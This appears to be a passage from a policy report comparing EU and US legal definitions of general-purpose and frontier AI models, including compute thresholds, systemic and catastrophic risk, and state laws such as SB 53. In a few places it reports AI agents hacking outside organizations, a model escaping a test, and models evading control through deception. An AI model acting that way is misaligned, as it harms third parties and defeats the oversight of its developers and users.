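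A model that passes the test can still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and one that fails may still qualify. The guidelines' examples of narrow models include ones that play chess, forecast the weather or generate music. The music generator is excluded even though it passes the test, because sung lyrics count as speech. A model that makes pictures from text usually counts as general because it can produce a wide range of images, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a model that can produce any kind of music.

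The guidelines also set out when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, which the Act had left open. It does so if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For example, a hospital would need about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 100 million tokens of medical notes. A third of Llama 3's training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the hospital would have to do about 50,000 times as much training to become a provider. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this threshold.

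If the firm can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the limit for modifying Llama 3. A firm may therefore become a provider after using much less compute if the original developer kept its training compute secret.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

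### The tier "with systemic risk"

A general-purpose model enters the higher tier if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which the Act defines as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Britain had defined frontier AI in almost the same words two months before the EU deal. The EU avoided the word "frontier" but kept the idea, and the Commission says "high-impact capabilities" doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability.

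The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 100 billion parameters to reach that threshold. Gupta and colleagues (2024) list compute estimates for nine models. Seven exceed 10^23 FLOP, but only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 exceed 10^25.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The provider may learn this before training begins. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and safeguards are not grounds for taking the model out of the tier. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Providers in this tier must test their models, assess and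 reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and hacking.

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that one failure could disrupt the whole system. The Act's definition keeps the idea of spread by requiring that the risk can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". It covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Unlike American laws on catastrophic risk, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists risks to fundamental rights first among systemic risks, before loss of control. A recital in the Act also mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

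The definition is narrowed further by the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Suppose thousands of employers use one leading model to rank applicants, and it marks women down slightly. This is systemic in the ordinary sense, since a single flaw affects applicants to all those employers. But a much smaller model could have the same bias, so the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. The risk of a model helping a beginner make a biological weapon fits the definition more easily.

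### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from companies, civil-society groups and governments. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among systemic risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could consider.

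The final Code, published that July, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, taking into account non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The Code therefore still covers discrimination, but each company largely decides whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination.

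Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic articles on existential risk from AI, see the influence of catastrophe narratives here. They note that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction" in a September 2023 speech, and that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on such risks, chaired one of the Code's working groups. Bengio's role can't fully explain why discrimination was demoted, because the same chairs oversaw the first draft, which included it. The requirement that risks be specific to advanced capabilities gave the drafters a legal reason to demote it.

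The Code also has limited legal force. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that it binds only its signatories, and that following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. Amendments in 2026 removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover discrimination by company B's hiring tool, whatever model the tool uses. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed those rules for many systems, to 2027 or 2028.

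### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which protect against some everyday harms, and attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. They also added protection against other everyday harms by banning AI systems meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, along with systems that lack reasonable safeguards against either.

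The term "general-purpose AI model" now also helps determine which regulator is in charge. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, the systems that the same company or corporate group builds on them. For example, the AI Office will usually supervise a hiring tool that company A builds on its own model, while a national authority will supervise an identical tool that company B builds on A's model.

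The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including access to its parameters and source code. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

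The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers in the systemic-risk tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) instead gives the date as September 1 and puts the number of companies at more than 30. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

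By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

A company could argue that a model under test falls within the definition's exception for research and development before release. The Commission could answer that, under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, and that providers in the higher tier must manage systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. The Commission's argument works best for a model that is already on sale. The exception looks stronger for a model that has never been released, although such a model could be the most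 dangerous of all. The problem would be the same if the Act used the term "foundation model" or "frontier model", because it comes from a rule about when a model reaches the market.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues examined how far other governments have followed the EU. Their August 2026 study covers the EU and nineteen countries without a leading AI developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Five researchers searched the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, used AI to help extract the relevant provisions, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They also took care to record where no rule existed.

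They compared definitions of general-purpose AI, or of a subclass such as generative AI, on six dimensions:

1. large scale
2. ability to perform a variety of tasks
3. training on vast amounts of unlabeled data
4. use as a foundation for other AI systems
5. advanced performance
6. potential for high impact, through market reach and risk

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition, for a total of 52. Over two thirds of the definitions didn't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, the feature that "general-purpose" is supposed to describe. Eighteen covered none of the six dimensions because they defined generative AI by its output. Half of the 52 described a model and only four described a system in the EU's sense, while many of the others were unclear about which they described.

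Definitions were less common in legally binding documents. Of the 101 laws and other documents in the study, 20 were binding, and only five of those contained a definition, compared with 37 of the other 81. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments are most precise where precision has the least consequence. The numbers support that, but a law without a definition isn't necessarily defective. A law against AI-made sexual images needs to define the images, but not the model that made them.

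Only the EU's definitions covered all six dimensions, partly because Schwab and colleagues, as they acknowledge, drew on the AI Act when they chose the dimensions. They also picked the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

South Korea is the most useful comparison for judging how much the term matters, because it evidently regulates powerful models without making generality part of the definition. None of its four definitions mentions the ability to do many tasks. Yet Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study besides the EU that brings models under its rules by a capability threshold or by official designation, and its binding law requires AI companies to assess risks.

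### Is "general-purpose" the better legal term?

Gupta and colleagues prefer the EU's term to "foundation" and "frontier", which they regard as specialists' terms with shifting and disputed meanings. They compared seven influential papers, laws and proposals and found that they differed on nearly everything, including which term to use, whether the training method mattered, and whether to count parameters, compute or both.

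They argue more broadly that regulators should look at data and measured capabilities instead of a model's size. Efficient methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given result, so a dangerous model may fall below any fixed threshold. They cite image-recognition models whose accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year while the number of operations needed to process one image fell by 42%. But the laws count the operations used in training, so the example supports the argument only indirectly. Small models can also beat large ones at narrow tasks, as in their image-segmentation example.

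If they are right about that, "general-purpose" doesn't help much. The EU uses the term they prefer but still depends on the compute thresholds they criticize. The term also excludes the small, specialized models that worry them.

The term has one clear advantage over "frontier", which is that a model remains general-purpose when a better one comes out. This suits the Act's lower tier, which is meant to inform the firms that build on a model, because a hospital still needs documentation for a three-year-old model. The EU also uses a relative standard for the higher tier, which is meant to monitor the most capable models.

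"General-purpose" has a smaller advantage over "foundation". It sounds less like praise, and its meaning is easier to guess. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that critics attacked the Act's definition as vague. The criticism has merit, because the Act's definition, like Stanford's, doesn't explain how to count tasks. A court would also have to decide what "significant", "competently" and "wide range" mean. In practice the 10^23 figure settles most cases, and it would do so equally well under either name.

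The vagueness matters little for the leading chatbots, which are general-purpose on any reading. It matters more for scientific models such as AlphaFold 3, which Bengio and colleagues consider general-purpose but which fails the Commission's test. If the Commission's view prevails, such a model stays outside both tiers even if it can design new toxins, because the Commission can place only general-purpose models in the systemic-risk tier.

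## "Frontier model" in United States law: compute thresholds and catastrophic risk

American definitions of the most capable models come from presidential orders and state laws. Since 2023 these have used four names: "dual-use foundation model", "covered model", "frontier model" and "covered frontier model". The first three share a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The duties varied much more than the threshold. One text required companies to send test results to the government, while another would have barred them from releasing a dangerous model.

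### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), came out two days before the Bletchley summit. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

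The first half of this definition follows Stanford's wording from 2021, and the second half resembles the danger-based definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*. But a company can't know before training how well a model will perform at dangerous tasks, so the order also had a simpler test. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The reports had to cover safety test results and the protection of the model's *weights* (its learned parameters). The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

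Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a starting threshold in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* that July. They liked that a compute threshold is simple and objective, that a developer can apply it in advance, and that anyone who can afford so much compute can probably afford to comply. They also warned that the same amount of compute would produce more capable models over time. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

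The order's two tests could give different results for the same model. Training a protein model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Its developer would have had to report it, although the model had too few parameters and too narrow a range of data to meet the main definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The biological threshold was the order's only provision aimed directly at small, specialized models, and none of the later state laws has an equivalent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

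### "Covered model" and the veto

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, had "Frontier" in its title, but its duties applied to "covered models", a term with no meaning outside the bill. Legislators changed the bill's tests several times. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an early version in which a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

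The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with less if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), instead required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model could create a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

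*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that this edit reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time. Under the May version, the category would have grown as developers learned to get more from less compute, whereas under the final version it could have shrunk as compute became cheaper. Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 operations. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations then costs $120 million to train and is covered. If the price of compute falls by a quarter, an identical model costs $90 million and is not covered, though it is just as dangerous. A state agency could have updated the compute threshold from 2027, but apart from inflation adjustments, only a new law could have changed the cost threshold.

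Under the bill, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a covered model down completely before training it. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", and would have needed an outside audit every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's definition because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law about the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, including whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

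The first objection is correct, but it is a reason to add small models to the law rather than to leave large ones out. The second objection holds for harms that depend on the setting, such as an unfair loan decision. It is weaker for the harms SB 1047 targeted, because a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in an ordinary chat window. The developer of a general model also can't know all the ways its customers will use it.

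Both objections apply equally to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and which Newsom signed exactly one year later. The bills differ most in what a developer must do once its model crosses the threshold. Newsom may have changed his mind about size, but he was probably more willing to accept a crude test when the duties were light.

### The California report

At the time of the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern generative AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. The group took his request to be mainly about frontier models. It left out AI's effects on work and data centers' effects on the environment, which it said deserved separate study. Rishi Bommasani, who was first author on Stanford's 2021 report on foundation models, was one of the two lead writers, and Percy Liang was an adviser.

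The report defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models and lists eight examples from March 2025. The law that California adopted six months later instead defines them by the number of operations used in training, with a threshold of 10^26. At least two of the report's examples would probably have been well below that threshold. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, the same number as the Llama 3 model that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a sixteenth of the threshold. Alibaba's QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb its developer would have needed 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about 35 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.

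Some members of the public had told the working group that its mix of terms was confusing, and legislators' staff seem to have been confused too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes frontier models as "also known as 'general purpose AI'". In the California report, "general-purpose AI" is another name for foundation models, a much larger group that includes frontier models. The analysis also expands FLOP as operations "per second", which confuses an amount of computation with a speed, a mistake Gupta and colleagues warned about. Neither mistake got into the statute, which defines its own terms. But judges sometimes consult committee reports when a law is unclear, and this analysis would not help them interpret these terms.

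### Three states, one definition

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), builds its category in steps:

1. A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
2. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.
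3. A *frontier developer* has trained such a model or started to.
4. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The phrase about generality of output resembles the condition the European Parliament added to Stanford's definition in 2023. The EU dropped "foundation model" a few months later, so a version of the Parliament's definition is now law in California but not in Europe.

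Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the model's languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments. The law doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. Its civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to the large developers.

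One chapter, on whistleblowers, uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model" in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the definition also covers smaller models. Suppose a safety tester at a frontier developer discovers that one of the company's small models can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The main part of the law doesn't treat this as a catastrophic risk because the model is too small, but the whistleblower chapter does. The company therefore may not punish the tester for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public.

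New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, the same thresholds as in the final SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarizes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to replace most of it.

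The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost exactly and no longer bars any release. It gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build on someone else's model.

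Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, but requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois does not require risk frameworks until a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

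### A classified threshold

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), uses cyber capabilities rather than a compute threshold. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision after consulting other officials.

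The label has few consequences for a developer that chooses not to take part in the order's voluntary framework. Under that framework, a company can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Agencies may also help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models to find weaknesses in their own software.

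The definition departs from the usual meaning of "frontier" in two ways. It doesn't require a model to be large or general, so a small program that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers could qualify. It also might not cover a model that led the world in biology but was mediocre at hacking, even if that model could help someone make a weapon. The states' definition would cover the biology model if it was trained with enough compute, but not the small hacking program.

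### Three models

Three hypothetical models show how much the choice of test matters. Model A has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Model B has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Model C is *distilled*, meaning its developer trained it on another model's output, in this case B's. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took only 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Suppose C is nearly as good as B at the tasks that worry regulators.

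| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, main definition | If good at dangerous tasks | If good at dangerous tasks | No, too few parameters |
| 2023 order, interim threshold | No | Yes | No, unless its data are mainly biological |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | If expected to match a 2024 model above 10^26 | Yes | Arguable |
| SB 1047, final | No | If training cost over $100 million | No |
| SB 53, RAISE as amended, SB 315 | No | Yes | No |
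| June 2026 order | Depends on hacking ability | Depends on hacking ability | Depends on hacking ability |

The May 2024 entry for C is arguable because that version referred to the performance expected from the amount of compute. C performs well because B does, and nobody would expect much from 7.2 × 10^23 operations alone.

Including the compute used to generate C's training text would bring C's total to about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, still less than a third of the threshold. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so 15 trillion tokens from B took 2 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations. C would cross the threshold only if the law also counted the compute used to train B. The three state laws do count earlier training when a developer modifies an existing model, but C is a new model with its own parameters. New York's original bill covered some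 distilled models, but the amendments removed that clause.

Model A could still become a frontier model if its developer put another 6.5 × 10^25 operations into reinforcement learning, which would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The rule that counts compute used after pre-training has become more useful as developers use more of their compute at that stage. However, a different company that downloads Model B and fine-tunes it lightly probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the laws count the compute that the developer itself used.

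A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. If a company with $2 billion in revenue trains B, it must publish a risk framework and summaries of its risk assessments. If a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains an identical model, it only has to publish the basic facts, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is true even if the start-up has raised billions from investors, because investment doesn't count as revenue.

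### What counts as a catastrophe

The three state laws define a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
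- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The laws exclude harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form, and they don't count a fall in share value as property damage. SB 1047 set a lower damage threshold, $500 million, and had no single-incident rule. It also ended its list of critical harms with a catch-all for other "grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

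A cyberattack that costs $2 billion fits the definition if a frontier model plans and carries it out by itself. It doesn't fit if a criminal gang directs the model at each step, because the gang's direction counts as human oversight. The definition would still cover a gang that gets expert help from the model with a nerve agent, since the clause on weapons applies even when there is human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered the gang's cyberattack if the target was critical infrastructure and the model supplied precise instructions.

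The kind of loss also matters. If the $2 billion consists of $800 million in destroyed equipment and data, $700 million in lost sales and a $500 million fall in the victim's share price, the equipment and data clearly count and the fall in share price clearly doesn't. Lawyers would argue about whether the lost sales are a loss of "intangible property", and the answer would decide whether the damage exceeds $1 billion.

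In the second case, 60 people in different places die by suicide over a year, each after long conversations with the same chatbot. More than 50 people have died, but not in a single incident, and encouraging suicide isn't on the list of causes. The argument for covering these deaths would have been slightly stronger under SB 1047, which included any serious crime in the state's penal code. But the bill required "mass casualties", which it did not define, and a court might not apply that phrase to separate deaths. Under the state laws in force or about to take effect, a developer must also report any "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes even one death. It is unclear whether a chatbot ignoring its developer's instructions on suicide would count as a loss of control.

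In the third case, a biased system wrongly rejects a million people's claims for public benefits worth $1,200 each, a total loss of $1.2 billion. Benefits may not count as property, but even if they do, the loss doesn't meet the legal definition of catastrophic risk, because the system hasn't made a weapon, committed a listed crime or evaded anyone's control. The same would be true if it rejected ten million claims. If the system is a small classifier, it also isn't a frontier model.

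| Event | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, RAISE as amended, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| A model carries out a cyberattack alone, causing $2 billion in property damage | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals direct the same attack | Mainly if it hits critical infrastructure | No |
| 60 separate deaths linked to a chatbot | Doubtful | No |
| A million wrongly rejected benefit claims | Very unlikely | No |

The list of causes therefore excludes more risks than the numerical thresholds do. The committee's analysis of SB 53 justifies the list using *marginal risk*, the California report's term for risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. A search engine can help someone find out which pathogens are deadliest, but a frontier model can also guide them through making one.

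This is a good reason to put weapons on the list. It doesn't explain why human direction should matter so much for cyberattacks, because the committee's own account of the danger includes models that write malicious code for people who lack the skill. It also doesn't justify leaving out the chatbot deaths, because search engines don't hold months-long conversations with people. The better argument for leaving out the deaths and the benefits system is that laws on product safety, discrimination and public benefits can deal with them. The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't show how well those laws work.

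### Compute, cost, capability and size

Compute is known before training and, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, is fairly easy for outsiders to verify. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A fixed threshold can also miss efficient models such as C while covering more and more ordinary models as routine compute use grows. The California committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much compute as models in 2023. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, so a model that took 100 times as many would use at least ten times the threshold amount.

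A cost test spares developers who can't afford much compliance work, but it measures danger even less directly than compute does, and it exempts larger training runs as prices fall. SB 1047 also relied on developers' own reasonable estimates of cost.

A capability test comes closest to measuring what regulators care about and is the only test in the table that could reliably cover C. But officials can't apply it until the model exists, which is too late for rules about training, and it is hard to design tests that measure a general model's abilities well. The test in the June 2026 order is also classified, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass or fail it, but means a company has to ask the government whether its own model is covered. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be much harder to defend if the company faced a fine for guessing wrong.

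*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also considers defining frontier models by how little regulators know about them. This approach is based on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which treats a chemical as "new" if it isn't on a federal list of known substances. A new AI model would count as frontier until officials understood its abilities and risks. This definition arguably best fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier", the place where known territory ends. No American law has adopted it, perhaps because someone would have to decide when a model is understood well enough.

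The revenue test in SB 53 measures the company rather than the model, and its purpose was to protect start-ups. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments added a $100 million revenue test to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". Legislators later raised the figure to $500 million. A revenue test is better suited to identifying companies that can afford to write long documents than to identifying models the public needs to know about.

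*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing thresholds to suit each rule's purpose, and argues that no single measure is adequate for every purpose. SB 53 partly follows this advice. It uses compute to select the models and revenue to select the companies with heavier duties, which must then define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. This order is sensible because compute is available before test results. The drawback is that companies set the capability thresholds themselves, and never have to set any for a model like C.

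### Keeping the definition up to date

The California report also recommends that governments be able to replace a measure entirely, as well as adjust its threshold. American export controls on high-performance computers illustrate the need for this. Maas notes that officials had to keep raising the speed threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that the unit of speed itself eventually became obsolete, and that for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

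An early version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology must now recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

The word "frontier" could affect how the threshold changes. The department must advise on how to keep the definition applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the best models of 2028 take 10^28 operations, the department would have reason to recommend raising the threshold, which could release Model B from the law even though it had become no safer. If SB 53 had kept the name "covered model" and required the department to track dangerous models, the same review might lead to a lower threshold. The department may still recommend measures other than compute, and the committee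 noted that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

A future federal law could let an agency update the definition. The agency would usually have to publish a proposed change and consider public comments, which can take months to years. Updating the definition has also become harder since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, and a court deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself what "small" meant. The same could happen with "frontier" unless Congress clearly gave an agency the power to define it.

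### The case for narrow definitions

A narrow definition puts duties on companies that can meet them. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million when California was debating SB 1047, so hardly any university or small business would have crossed that threshold unintentionally. A fixed number also lets a company find out whether the law applies without hiring a lawyer to interpret "significant generality" or waiting for a regulator's decision. Companies above the threshold also know the most about new abilities, so the public can learn a good deal from disclosure by a few of them.

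Their narrow scope also helped these laws pass. SB 1047, which included duties that could have blocked a model's release, did not become law. For SB 53, the committee lists more than a dozen changes that legislators made in response to opponents, including the removal of audits, the higher revenue threshold and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but several industry groups still opposed it or wanted further changes. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text in New York resulted from a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

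This history is better evidence for narrow duties than for narrow definitions. Newsom vetoed the final SB 1047 even though it covered about as few models as SB 53 does. Illinois then restored the audits without widening the definition, which shows that legislators can strengthen a law of this kind once it has passed elsewhere. No state has expanded the list of causes, which all three share.

California's legislature recognized the main weakness of its approach. The findings in SB 53 state that models that are developed by smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Because the law requires reports only on the largest models, it will give legislators little warning of when that time has come. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller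 models, but a company that has never trained a frontier model has no duty under the law to report anything to the state.

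## The 2026 US order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

In June 2026, President Trump's administration adopted the term "covered frontier model" for models that are exceptionally good at hacking. In September it renamed AI as a whole. Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". So far the order has not changed which systems any law covers. But researchers already used "superintelligence" for machines that far surpass people, and a bill in Congress would ban such machines, so the term now has two very different meanings in Washington.

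### What the order changes

Trump announced the name at the United Nations on September 22 (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). He then asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and that the order cites no other consultation. Trump signed the order on September 29.

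The order applies to new official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It doesn't require anyone to rewrite existing government documents, including regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential orders, and it can't amend a statute. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that agencies must comply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law". For example, if an agency awarded a grant for "AI research" in August and posts a report on it in November, the grant keeps its wording, but the report should refer to "SI research".

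One clause goes beyond replacing words and says the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting", as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the order. Taken literally, this might let an agency ignore a letter that asks about "AI". But the order gives way to other law, so an agency probably couldn't refuse a records request or an appeal because of the writer's vocabulary.

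The order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Congress enacted that definition in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. It covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, such systems perceive their environment, turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options.

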